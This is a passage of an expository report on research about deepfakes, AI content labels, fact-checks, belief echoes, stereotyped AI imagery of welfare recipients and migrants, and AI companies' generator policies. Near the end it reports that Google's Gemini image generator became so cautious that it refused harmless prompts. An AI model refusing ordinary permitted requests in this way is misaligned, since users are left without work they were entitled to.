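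Spearing and colleagues suggest that people notice the oddities of a synthetic voice more easily in an accent they know well. Among unwarned viewers, those who suspected a fake thought Whittaker less guilty, but only when the witness sounded British (a correlation of −0.24, compared with −0.10 for the Indian accent). This is weak evidence because, with about 250 people in each group, the two correlations do not differ reliably. If they are right, people are worse at noticing a fake member of a group they don't belong to, and hostile viewers of stereotyped clips are usually outsiders.

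Neither study measured prejudice. The accent result does not show how participants felt about Indian people, and an average over 1,250 people could hide opposite reactions among more and less prejudiced participants. The experiments show that a fake keeps some influence after a warning, but not that prejudice causes this or that warnings work less well on prejudiced viewers.

### "Made with AI" and "false"

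The researchers in these experiments warned people that the video was fabricated, and Spearing and colleagues added that its content was probably false. AI labels don't indicate whether content is true, as these examples about food stamps show.

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Made with AI | A generated picture of a shopper, captioned with the correct average benefit | The Atlanta interview |
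| Not made with AI | A news photograph with an accurate caption | A real woman's joke, edited so that she seems serious |

A platform that labels everything made with AI gives the generated shopper and the Atlanta interview the same label and leaves the edited joke unlabeled.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels about how an image was made with labels about its potential to mislead. In two experiments, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had found to be both AI-generated and misleading. The label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. A label that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled lowered belief the most, by 0.34. An effect of 0.14 means that about 56% of people who see no label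 believe the claim more strongly than the average person who sees the "AI-Generated" label, compared with 50% if the label did nothing.

The wording mattered more for sharing. "False" and "Manipulated" both made people less willing to share the post, while "AI-Generated" had no detectable effect. Someone who likes a clip about welfare cheats for its message can accept that AI made it and still share it, like the person Axios described. These results reflect what people said they would do, which may differ from what they actually share.

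In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with images generated or altered with AI, and asked whether each event had happened. The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" lowered belief by similar amounts, 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. But the explanatory text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so the experiment did not fully separate the effects of the two messages. The researchers think that people treat any label as a general signal to be careful.

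Other experiments have found that people understand AI labels but don't respond differently to the content. In *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images made people think that humans were less involved in creating them, but did not change how true people thought the images were or how willing they were to engage with them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies, which moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Among people told who or what had written the message, 92% believed the label, but those who thought an AI was the author changed their minds as much as everyone else.

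The value of footage as evidence depends on where it came from, whereas an argument can reasonably be judged without regard to its author. But viewers who take a clip as an illustration of a claim about a group treat it like an argument, so a label gives them no reason to change their minds about the claim.

When labels lower belief in false claims, they also lower belief in true ones. Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, had 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judge 24 posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Labels on the AI images reduced belief in both the false and the true claims. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, found the same for political news, and people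 also became less willing to share the true posts. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found the same effect for a written article in a representative sample of British adults.

In a study of text posts reported by The Debrief, disclosing AI authorship made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. The researchers had not expected this. In most of the experiments with images, labels reduced belief in falsehoods, so the effect may be limited to text.

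More detailed disclosure might help viewers tell which AI-generated images are meant to illustrate and which are meant to deceive. For *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) built a prototype in which creators state which parts of an image they generated, how and why. Fifteen viewers used these disclosures to judge posts about a war, but even when they approved of a disclosure, they did not always trust what the post depicted. The system also depends on creators being honest, and someone who fabricates clips of migrants for money has little reason to disclose it.

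### What a missing label suggests

Viewers who get used to AI labels may assume that unlabelled items are real. Researchers call this the *implied authenticity effect*. In the experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, people who had seen some labelled images thought unlabelled images slightly more likely to show real events, by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the labels themselves. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labelling only some AI images made the rest seem more authentic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that when AI images had labels, people became more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made pictures, such as old photographs with a new caption.

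How much trust an unlabelled item deserves depends on how many fakes the platforms catch. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) examined posts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026, mostly about subjects such as war and elections. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts the researchers identified as deepfakes. This figure is a rough guide to how often platforms miss AI video, because it comes from a hand-checked sample of 500 posts and the researchers also counted realistic fakes made without AI, such as video game footage.

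The researchers also uploaded new files made with ten popular AI tools and waited 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, although nearly all the files contained machine-readable markers of their origin. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. TikTok missed both the image and the video made with OpenAI's tools. The platforms also removed most of these markers, which makes a fake harder to recognise when someone downloads it and posts it elsewhere.

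Suppose a platform labels 33% of deepfakes and never labels a real video by mistake. Since 67% of deepfakes and all real videos then go unlabeled, a missing label should multiply the odds that a clip is fake by 0.67. Someone who thought the clip equally likely to be real or fake should lower their estimate of the chance that it is fake from 50% to 40%. This small reassurance disappears if the viewer knows that the clip was downloaded from another platform.

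The same figures help to estimate whether partial labelling does more good than harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that a label lowered belief in an AI image by 0.091 and that seeing labels elsewhere raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019. If a platform labels a share *s* of its fakes, average belief in them changes by:

change = −0.091*s* + 0.019(1 − *s*)

If 33% of AI images are labelled, average belief in AI images falls by 0.017, about a fifth of what full labelling would achieve. Labelling would increase belief in them overall only if fewer than about 17% were labelled. That threshold may be too high, because the rise in belief in unlabelled images was clearest for authentic photographs, where it is welcome. For unlabelled AI images the rise was only 0.011, too small to distinguish from zero, which would put the threshold at about 11%.

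This calculation assumes that people notice the labels, which neither help nor falsely reassure viewers who miss them. Participants in these experiments saw a clear mark on a post they had to judge, but most of the people who commented on the Atlanta interview overlooked or ignored its tag and watermark. Instagram and YouTube put some of their AI labels only in a post's description, which takes one or two taps to open.

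### Doubt about real footage

Warnings and labels can also make people doubt things that are real. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the real recording of Carter was a deepfake, they became more inclined to believe it was fake, and the share who judged him guilty after watching it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. In Spearing and colleagues' experiment, people who read the deepfake warning also found the voiceover about the witness less reliable, although the warning concerned only the video.

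People also suspect real pictures without any prompting. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many who saw the photograph later thought it was synthetic. People who thought their picture was synthetic, rightly or wrongly, were about 10 percentage points less interested in the outlet's newsletter and rated the outlet lower. The researchers conclude that the belief drives the behaviour, but they randomly assigned only the pictures, so people who already distrusted an outlet may have been quicker to suspect its photographs.

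Because people know that fakes exist, anyone embarrassed or incriminated by genuine evidence can dismiss it as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the *liar's dividend*. The Sudanese army's supporters dismissed the videos of Hemedti in the same way.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals fake. In five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, participants learned of a real scandal over a politician's offensive or embarrassing remarks. Some then read a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake. When participants had read about the scandal, the false denial raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations compared with silence. In one experiment it cut the share of people who opposed the politician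 from 44% to between 32% and 34%. When participants had seen video of the scandal, denials mostly failed to raise support. A denial that blamed political opponents did raise it by 0.14 standard deviations in a test just after the 2022 elections, though it had not done so the year before.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a large benefit to politicians from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. Early in 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, with the suggestion that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated one politician's leadership ability at 4.39 out of 7 and the other's at 4.07, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology. They were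 also more likely to think the video was fake.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Grohmann and colleagues compared the lie with an apology, which confirms the misconduct, while Schiff and colleagues compared lies about video with silence. Part of the gap in the German experiment therefore reflects the damage done by admitting guilt. In the researchers' analysis, belief that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the difference (0.20 of 1.22 points), which supports this interpretation. The German participants also knew little about the politicians, whereas some of the Americans had seen the scandals before. Both teams finished before Sora 2 appeared, and claims that footage is fake have become more plausible since then.

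An outsider's false accusation can work as well as the politician's own. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed Dutch participants an authentic political speech and then a bogus fact-check that called it either inaccurate or a deepfake. Both accusations made the speech less credible, and the effect lasted three days. Participants found the deepfake accusation harder to believe than the accusation of inaccuracy. Here too, their opinions on the policy in the speech did not change.

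None of these experiments used footage of a member of a disliked group. Going by the experiments on unwelcome true news, a viewer who resents migrants would probably be quick to dismiss a genuine video of someone mistreating a migrant, and a wrongly applied AI label would make the claim that it is fake more convincing.

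## What corrections leave in place: attitudes to people and groups

Someone who accepts that the Atlanta interview never happened has changed a belief, but may still feel as hostile to people on food stamps as they did while watching. Hostility is an attitude, meaning a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a person or group. Researchers measure attitudes by asking, for example, how warmly people feel towards someone or whether they would vote for them. A fact-check can provide evidence against a belief, but it cannot prove an attitude false and can only remove one of the reasons for it.

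Under Bayes' rule, once viewer A learns that the food-stamp video is fake, A's estimate of the probability that the fraud is common should return to 60%. The rule doesn't cover the irritation that A felt while watching.

### Belief echoes

The political scientist Emily Thorson calls an attitude that outlasts the belief behind it a *belief echo*. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which negative political information kept shaping people's attitudes after a correction had discredited it, even when the correction came immediately, which fact-checkers can rarely manage. Her doctoral dissertation of the same title (2014) reports that the echo remained even when people fully believed the correction.

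A belief echo affects attitudes, whereas the continued influence effect affects how people explain events. The students who read about the warehouse fire went on using the paint and gas to explain what happened. Someone with a belief echo may never mention the false accusation again, and may answer every factual question about it correctly, but still thinks less of the person it was about.

Thorson distinguishes two kinds of belief echo. An *affective* echo arises largely without conscious thought, because bad news moves people's evaluations more than its correction does. Suppose an accusation lowers a voter's opinion of a candidate by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and a correction that the voter fully believes raises it by 7. The voter now rates the candidate 3 points lower than before and could not justify the difference.

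In a *cognitive* echo, the voter accepts that an accusation was false but consciously infers that its existence makes other bad things about the candidate more likely to be true. This inference can follow Bayes' rule. Suppose the voter thinks there is a 30% chance that the candidate is dishonest, and that dishonest candidates attract false accusations 1.5 times as often as honest ones. The false accusation then raises the estimate to 39%. The size of the increase depends on that ratio. Rumours about a politician may sometimes start from a real weakness, but whoever made the Atlanta interview needed only a prompt, so the ratio for a clip like that should be close to 1.

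In Thorson's experiments, affective echoes appeared across party lines, while cognitive echoes were more likely when the falsehood supported what a person already thought. If prejudice works the same way as partisanship, people who already think that food stamp recipients cheat would be more likely to conclude that there must be something behind all these videos.

False claims do not always affect attitudes after they are corrected. In *Did he or didn't he?*, retracted claims of misconduct had little or no lasting effect on people's impressions of the accused. Thorson also found that politicians who make false claims lose support themselves. That may restrain candidates, but the people who ran anti-migrant pages from Sri Lanka and Pakistan had no reputation in Britain to lose.

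### Reputations after a fact-check

Two experiments with fake videos of politicians reached different conclusions about whether a fact-check repairs the damage to their reputations. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, reports one of them, and Petrova (2026) describes its method in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. In 2021 the researchers recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and showed them either a genuine political speech or a manipulated one. In the American fake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme speech against immigration. Some participants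 read general advice on spotting false news beforehand, and others read a fact-check straight afterwards. The researchers questioned everyone again two and five days later.

Most people in both countries found the fakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, and the fact-checks lowered belief further. Their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell, and the fact-checks did not reverse the fall. The general advice had almost no effect. Ching and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hameleers and others in which a deepfake also damaged attitudes to a politician even though viewers did not rate it as credible.

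Dan ran the other experiment, with 2,085 people. Fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice worsened attitudes, emotions and voting intentions towards that politician. Videos made with conventional editing did as much harm as deepfakes. A journalistic fact-check reduced the damage substantially, and in some cases removed it.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a fact-check can only undo the part of the damage that depends on belief. A simple way to write this is:

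damage = e + w × p

Here p is how likely the viewer thinks it is that the footage is real, w is how much a viewer who was certain of it would mark the politician down, and e is the damage that comes from merely having seen and heard the thing. A fact-check lowers p and leaves e alone. In this example, with invented numbers, w is 20 points in both cases:

| | e | p before the fact-check | Damage before | p after the fact-check | Damage after |
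|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible scandal | 1 | 70% | 15 | 10% | 3 |
| Speech wildly out of character | 4 | 20% | 8 | 10% | 6 |

Both fact-checks leave viewers 90% sure that the video is fake. One removes 80% of the damage, but the fact-check of the out-of-character speech removes only 25%, because hardly anyone had believed the speech before the correction. The Pelosi and Buma videos fit the lower row. Whether Dan's videos fit the upper row depends on how many viewers believed them. The reputational results alone don't establish this, but a sex scandal is surely easier to believe of a politician than a sudden conversion to the other side's cause.

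The effect of a fact-check on attitudes may also depend on what it refutes. The fact-checks in the Pelosi and Buma experiment rebutted the statements in the videos point by point. Learning that a speech was full of false claims gives readers no reason to think better of the apparent speaker, unless they also conclude that the speech never took place. Some evidently did conclude this, since belief in the footage fell. A fact-check that clears a politician of a scandal removes the reason for disapproval more directly.

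Neither pair of fakes confirmed what hostile viewers thought of the target. Pelosi's critics did not dislike her for siding with the rioters, and her supporters' opinion of her fell most. Petrova explains that people who already disliked the politicians could hardly think worse of them. If stereotyped clips work the same way, the most hostile viewers would change least, and a clip about food stamps would do the most damage among people who had been sympathetic or indifferent.

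The damage to opinions of Pelosi and Buma had largely faded by the end of the week. That is reassuring about a single clip, but less so for people who keep seeing new ones. Suppose a clip lowers someone's opinion by 4 points and 70% of the drop carries over from each day to the next. After five days, 17% of the drop is left. But someone who saw a new clip like this every day would settle about 13 points below where they started (4 ÷ (1 − 0.7)). This assumes that the effects add up, and the evidence for that is mixed. Seeing the fake twice lowered opinions further among the Americans but not among the Dutch, and it did not make the Americans believe the fake any more.

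The formula also helps explain the effect of warnings about faked confessions, which likewise reduced but did not end the harm to the accused. Some of the remaining harm was doubt, and some may have been e.

### From one example to a group

A fact-check can restore Pelosi's reputation, but the woman in the Atlanta interview is not a real person, so any harm the clip does falls on the people she resembles.

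People generalise too readily from a single vivid case. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980), in *Insensitivity to Sample Bias*, gave participants a magazine account of a woman who had lived on welfare for many years in a squalid and chaotic household. Some also read figures on how long people stay on welfare, which either made her case look ordinary or showed that most recipients leave within a few years. Participants who read about her judged welfare recipients more harshly than people who had not, and it made hardly any difference which figures they had seen. In another experiment, people watched an interview with a man introduced as a prison guard, who seemed either humane or brutal. They generalised from him to guards as a whole, even when told that he was quite unlike his colleagues.

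In Bayesian terms, a case chosen because it is unusual should have a likelihood ratio of about 1, but readers seem to have treated it as higher. They had some excuse in the welfare experiment. The figures covered only the length of time on welfare and did not show that the woman's housekeeping or her children's troubles were unusual, so a reader could accept them and still think that many recipients lived as she did. This defence is weaker in the case of the prison guard.

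Viewers who see a fact-check of a stereotyped clip are asked to make much the same adjustment, giving no weight to an example they have just watched. It may be easier to disregard a woman who never existed than one who was real but untypical. But in Ecker and colleagues' robbery experiment, students kept mentioning Aboriginal men after reading that the robbers were not Aboriginal. Neither result settles what viewers of a debunked clip think about the group.

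### Stereotyped images that claim nothing

Many stereotyped images, such as an AI-made portrait captioned "accountant", don't claim that anything happened, so a fact-checker has nothing to refute. But a viewer who sees enough portraits of male accountants may change their idea of who does the job.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2025), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, tested this with faces made by Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, and by versions of it that they had altered to produce more varied people. In each of four experiments, participants described six faces and then estimated a percentage. In one experiment they saw six accountants, mathematicians or tailors, either all men or half of them women, and estimated what percentage of people in that occupation in the United States are male. In another they saw six Middle Eastern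 men, either all bearded or with varying facial hair, and estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. In the other two they estimated the percentage of white people in an occupation and the percentage of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads. Separate groups of 135 answered the same questions without seeing any faces.

Compared with those groups, varied faces lowered the estimates in all four experiments, and uniform faces raised them in three. In the fourth, on race and occupation, six white faces made no significant difference.

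Half of the participants read that an AI had made the pictures and half that an artist had. The estimates did not differ significantly between the two groups, and AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that the content of the pictures drove the effect, whatever their source. But a picture by an artist is no better evidence of how many accountants are men than a picture by an AI, so there was little reason for the two labels to have different effects. The experiment did not include faces that participants took for photographs of real people, where a label might have mattered. The researchers also chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized difference, so they could have missed a small one.

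"Bias" in these experiments means a higher estimate, which is not always less accurate. Someone who thinks that few accountants are men may move closer to the truth after seeing pictures of six male ones. The participants answered straight after describing the faces one by one, so the experiments show that a handful of AI-made pictures can change a stereotype, at least for a few minutes. The participants were not asked whether they liked the group any less.

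AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, came closer to that with 1,800 Americans and pictures from popular culture rather than AI-generated ones. In one of their three experiments, people saw eight fashion magazine covers showing either only white models or a racially diverse set, then rated how strongly they associated words such as "beautiful" and "classy" with each racial group. The researchers conclude that diverse images can reduce biased perceptions of minorities and that uniform ones may reinforce them.

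Another set of experiments on AI images, reported by Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, found less of an effect. In these experiments, 1,881 Americans tried out what they thought was a prototype image generator. Participants chose prompts for twelve occupations, six stereotypically male, such as physicist, and six stereotypically female, such as nurse. Each prompt brought up four portraits, and the researchers controlled how many were of women. A comparison group saw only objects, such as books and phones.

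Participants then took an implicit association test, which infers associations from how quickly people sort words using two keys. Someone who links men with brilliance will be quicker when "he" and "genius" share a key than when "she" and "genius" do. In the table, zero means no difference and higher scores mean a stronger link between men and brilliance.

| Images shown | First experiment (833 people) | Second experiment (523) | Third experiment (525) |
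|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| None | not tested | 0.18 | not tested |
| All four portraits fit the stereotype | 0.18 | not tested | not tested |
| Three of the four fit it | 0.15 | not tested | not tested |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | not tested | 0.17 |
| All four go against it | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped portraits did not strengthen the association. Participants who saw only male physicists and female nurses scored slightly lower than those who saw only objects, and the margin of error rules out an increase of more than about 0.16 standard deviations. Explicit beliefs about men, women and brilliance did not change either.

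In the first experiment, portraits that went against the stereotype weakened the association by 0.29 standard deviations compared with images of objects. In the second, the reduction was significant only in comparison with people who had seen no images (p = 0.049). There was no reduction in the third. The simple average of the three comparisons with objects is about 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.12, so the portraits may have had a small effect or no effect. Sim and colleagues ran the third experiment in February 2025, shortly after the presidential inauguration, and wonder whether heavy news coverage of diversity programmes had made people less receptive. They have no data to test this, and chance is the simpler explanation.

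The two groups of researchers measured different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Most Americans can only guess how many Middle Eastern men have beards, and six pictures give them something to base their guess on. People have been absorbing the association between men and brilliance since childhood, and Sim and colleagues suggest that a few more pictures consistent with it add little. The "welfare queen" stereotype is closer to the second case for Americans who have heard it for decades.

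In Sim and colleagues' first two experiments, people who used image generators more often also held more sexist views. The data are consistent with two explanations: seeing many stereotyped pictures over a long time may have made people more sexist, or more sexist people may be keener on image generators.

### A rumour that leaves hostility behind

Unlike a portrait of an accountant, a clip of a welfare cheat or a violent migrant implies wrongdoing by a group. The closest experiment on such accusations took place in India after the 2021 state elections in West Bengal. In *Misinformation, Narratives, and Intergroup Attitudes*, Daxecker, Fjelde and Prasad (2025) showed people a piece of misinformation that played on divisions between groups. They randomly chose whether each person answered questions about the other group before or after reading it. People who answered afterwards were more hostile,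 and a correction did not reduce the hostility.

Daxecker and colleagues argue that misinformation of this kind may not work through factual beliefs at all. If so, the term e would account for nearly all of the harm in the formula for damaged reputations. They also suggest that politicians add to the harm by fitting each false story into a larger narrative of threat, so a reader who stops believing one story still has the narrative.

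One limitation of the design is that the people who answered first had read nothing. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a false message about group divisions, but a true message on the same subject might have raised hostility as much. Some of the effect could come from thinking about the conflict just before answering. If so, that would explain why the correction failed, since it kept readers thinking about the conflict.

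### Corrected figures, unchanged attitudes

Fact-checking an event does not correct the claim about the group, so the obvious remedy is to correct that claim with figures. Several teams have tried this on welfare and immigration, the subjects of most of the stereotyped clips described above.

*Racialized Misinformation, Factual Corrections, and Prejudicial Attitudes* (Yeung and Glasgow, 2025) reports three experiments with 8,306 Americans. In two of them, participants learned that Black people make up a smaller share of welfare recipients than white people do. In the third, they learned that immigrants commit crimes at a lower rate than people born in the country. The corrections significantly reduced misperceptions of both groups, but they had little or no effect on several measures of prejudice. With samples this large, the experiments would probably have detected a sizeable effect.

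One reason may be that the facts about welfare did not contradict the stereotype very directly. The stereotypical "welfare queen" is a cheat, and a person can learn that most recipients are not Black and still think that the Black ones cheat. However, the figure for crime directly contradicts its stereotype, and it did no better.

In *Race and Redistribution in the United States*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2022) measured support for welfare rather than prejudice. In two experiments with 9,775 people, designed so that participants did best by answering honestly, 86% greatly overestimated the share of welfare recipients who are Black. Accurate information about the racial mix did not change support for welfare, compared with no information. Akesson and colleagues also found that prompting people to think about recipients' race lowered their support even when their beliefs stayed the same.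 The accurate figures may have had no effect because they gave people a reason to be more generous but also reminded them of race, and the two effects cancelled out. A fact-checker who answers a racist clip about food stamps by listing recipients' race would risk the same result.

People can also keep an attitude after a correction by shifting to a different reason for it. Rovelo and colleagues cite research by Lergetporer and others in which information about immigrants' effect on the economy eased people's economic worries without improving their overall view of immigration. They looked for an explanation in their own experiment on food stamps (SNAP). They told all 962 participants that 8.6% of white Americans received SNAP benefits and asked them to guess the percentage for Mexican immigrants. Half then learned the real figure, 15.15%. People who had guessed too high lowered their estimates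 and people who had guessed too low raised them, so participants accepted the figure. Those who had overestimated were no more likely afterwards to support more immigration (p = 0.29) or more money for SNAP (p = 0.74). They also did not become more worried about immigrants' effect on American culture, so they had not shifted to a cultural objection.

The researchers also asked what percentage of Mexican immigrants *should* be allowed on SNAP. If people shift their standard to protect an attitude, learning that fewer immigrants use the programme than they had thought should make them want even fewer to use it. Among everyone who had overestimated, the acceptable share fell by 2.8 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.23). Among the half who had overestimated most, it fell by 9.8 points (p = 0.004). Rovelo and colleagues had not planned this split and warn against drawing strong conclusions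 from it. By implication, the acceptable share rose by roughly 4 points among the other half, so there was no general tendency to lower the standard.

Even the 9.8-point shift may not reflect motivated reasoning. Suppose a participant thinks everyone who is poor enough should get food stamps, and guesses that 40% of Mexican immigrants are that poor. On learning that only 15% receive them, the participant may conclude that fewer are poor and lower the acceptable share to match, without any wish to keep immigrants out. This would most affect the people with the highest guesses, and the shift appeared among them. The accurate figure was lower than many people had guessed but still about 1.8 times the figure for white Americans, so someone who disapproves of immigrants receiving benefits could also reasonably think it supported their view.

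### Corrections that did change attitudes

Some corrections have changed attitudes as well as beliefs. *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* (Dolan, 2020) describes a study by the economist Diego Ubfal and colleagues, in which accurate information about the size and characteristics of the immigrant population made Americans' attitudes to immigrants less negative for at least a month. Ubfal hoped that this could eventually reduce prejudice.

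This is hard to reconcile with Yeung and Glasgow's results. The number of facts people received may partly explain the difference. An attitude to immigrants could rest on several beliefs, such as those about their numbers, jobs and crime rate, with each having a small effect. Correcting several of these beliefs would then change the attitude noticeably, even if correcting only one would not. The studies also used different measures, and it is easier to say something kinder about immigration than to score lower on a scale of prejudice.

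*Misperceptions about Refugee Policy* reports that many Americans were wrong about both what refugee policy is and what it leads to. Correcting beliefs about the policy increased support for refugees, but correcting beliefs about its outcomes, including how many refugees there are, how much crime they commit and how many depend on welfare, had no effect on attitudes. Most anti-migrant clips are about these outcomes.

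In the Niskanen Center interview *The Impact of Policy Misinformation*, Thorson offers a reason for the difference. Few people learn how programmes such as refugee admission or Social Security work, so they guess from what they do know, often wrongly. They accept corrections, can recall them up to a month later, and tend to support the policies more once they understand them. These guesses probably have little to do with feelings about refugees. But a belief that refugees are criminals may result from disliking them, and correcting it would then remove a justification without changing the dislike.

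If the same holds for food stamps, a fact-check of a stereotyped clip might do more good by explaining the programme than by defending the people in it. Few viewers of the Atlanta interview can have known the maximum allotment for a household in Georgia. With that figure, they could have seen that the woman's $2,500 was implausible and that SNAP is less generous than they may have thought. Miller's fact-check of another food-stamp video included a limit of this kind, but nobody measured what its readers thought of the programme or its recipients afterwards.

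## Rules for AI generators on stereotyped depictions

Fact-checks begin after people have seen a clip, and even good ones usually don't change attitudes toward the group it depicts. The companies that run AI generators can act earlier, when someone asks for the clip. Their published rules are fairly strict about depicting real people but much less strict about invented ones, such as the woman in the Atlanta interview.

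### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect in their present form on 20 November, ban harassment, defamation, hate-based violence and "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They also ban using a real person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They don't mention stereotypes, or hateful content that stops short of harassment or violence. Making a fake interview and passing it off as news breaks the rule on deceit, but making the same interview and labelling it as AI probably doesn't, even if the maker sees other people misunderstand it.

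OpenAI's filters apply a more detailed standard than this public list. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on its current image generator, treats hate as a separate category. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce images that break its rules. With the larger of two models, the hate prompts led to an acceptable image 87.7% of the time, the filters stopped 11.9%, and a forbidden image got through 0.36% of the time. But OpenAI judged the images by its own policy, so a realistic picture of a welfare cheat would count as a failure only if that policy forbids it.

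Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which the company rewrote in December 2024, explicitly bans hate speech and harassment. It also bans impersonating someone to deceive, and allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes.

Meta's standard on hateful conduct, which it loosened in January 2025, covers whatever people post on Facebook and Instagram, AI-made or not. It bans attacks on people for their race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. The only stereotypes it names are dehumanising ones with a history of use against a group, such as blackface. Income is not a protected characteristic, so a clip about "people on food stamps" falls outside the rule unless a moderator decides it is really about race.

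xAI, the maker of Grok, published its acceptable use policy in January 2025, and it was the loosest of the four. It required users to obey the law and not harm people, and one of its few specific bans was on pornographic depictions of real people, which Grok produced anyway. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li et al., 2026), a review of image generators, describes an investigation by Canada's privacy commissioner, who found in June 2026 that X and xAI had not obtained valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes. The commissioner cited news estimates of about 1.8 million sexualised images since late December 2025. The companies promised quarterly reports and yearly independent audits.

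Most of these rules depend on an identifiable victim. In October 2025, for example, weeks after Sora 2 came out, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, because users had made clips that the company and the estate considered disrespectful. OpenAI acknowledged strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but said that their families should ultimately have a say in how others use their likeness, and it let other estates opt out too. Nobody can opt out on behalf of the woman in the Atlanta interview, because the people the clip harms only resemble her and have no rights to her likeness.

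### The video tools still on offer

OpenAI has closed Sora, the app that produced the Atlanta interview. On 23 March 2026 it published an overview of the app's safeguards, summarised in Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. Every video had hidden data about its origin, many had a moving watermark with the creator's name, and users who uploaded someone's picture had to declare that the person had consented. A day later OpenAI announced that it was closing the app (AP, 2026).

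According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the Sora app and website shut on 26 April, and the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use Sora, is 24 September. ChatGPT will not generate video either. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) attributes the closure to the cost of computing power and the company's turn towards business customers. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, reports complaints from civil society that people harmed by the videos had no redress.

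Other companies' tools remain available. Fakes from Google's AI tools were still appearing in September 2026, when Full Fact traced the clip of a supposed asylum seeker to them. Wu and colleagues' list of generators available in October 2026 includes xAI's Grok Imagine and Kling 3.0 Omni, from a Chinese family of video and image models. It also includes generators with open weights, which anyone can download and run privately. One is Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, which makes still images. Alibaba and Tencent have also released video models with open weights. Companies cannot see the requests people make to a downloaded model, or withdraw it.

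### Google's forced diversity and OpenAI's looser rules

A generator also has to fill in whatever the user leaves out. If someone asks for "a doctor" without specifying race or sex, a model tends to draw the kind of picture most common in its training data. In tests with such prompts, described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company's older generator, DALL·E 3, drew men 86% of the time and white people 90% of the time. The newer one, built into GPT-4o, drew men 79% of the time and white people 67% of the time. If a model draws benefits claimants as the same race every time the user leaves race unspecified, the stereotype comes from the company's product, not from the user.

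Google tried to correct this tendency in its Gemini chatbot and went too far. In February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for America's founding fathers produced a similar mixture. On 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said Google had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless prompts. Google began to restore the feature in late August, with a newer model.

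Google's instruction to diversify the people in generated images was a reasonable remedy for a prompt like "a doctor" but absurd for a historical scene, and the model applied it to both. Any rule against stereotyped depictions could fail in the same way. An instruction never to show a Black woman cheating on benefits, for example, would get in the way of someone making a film about Reagan's 1976 campaign.

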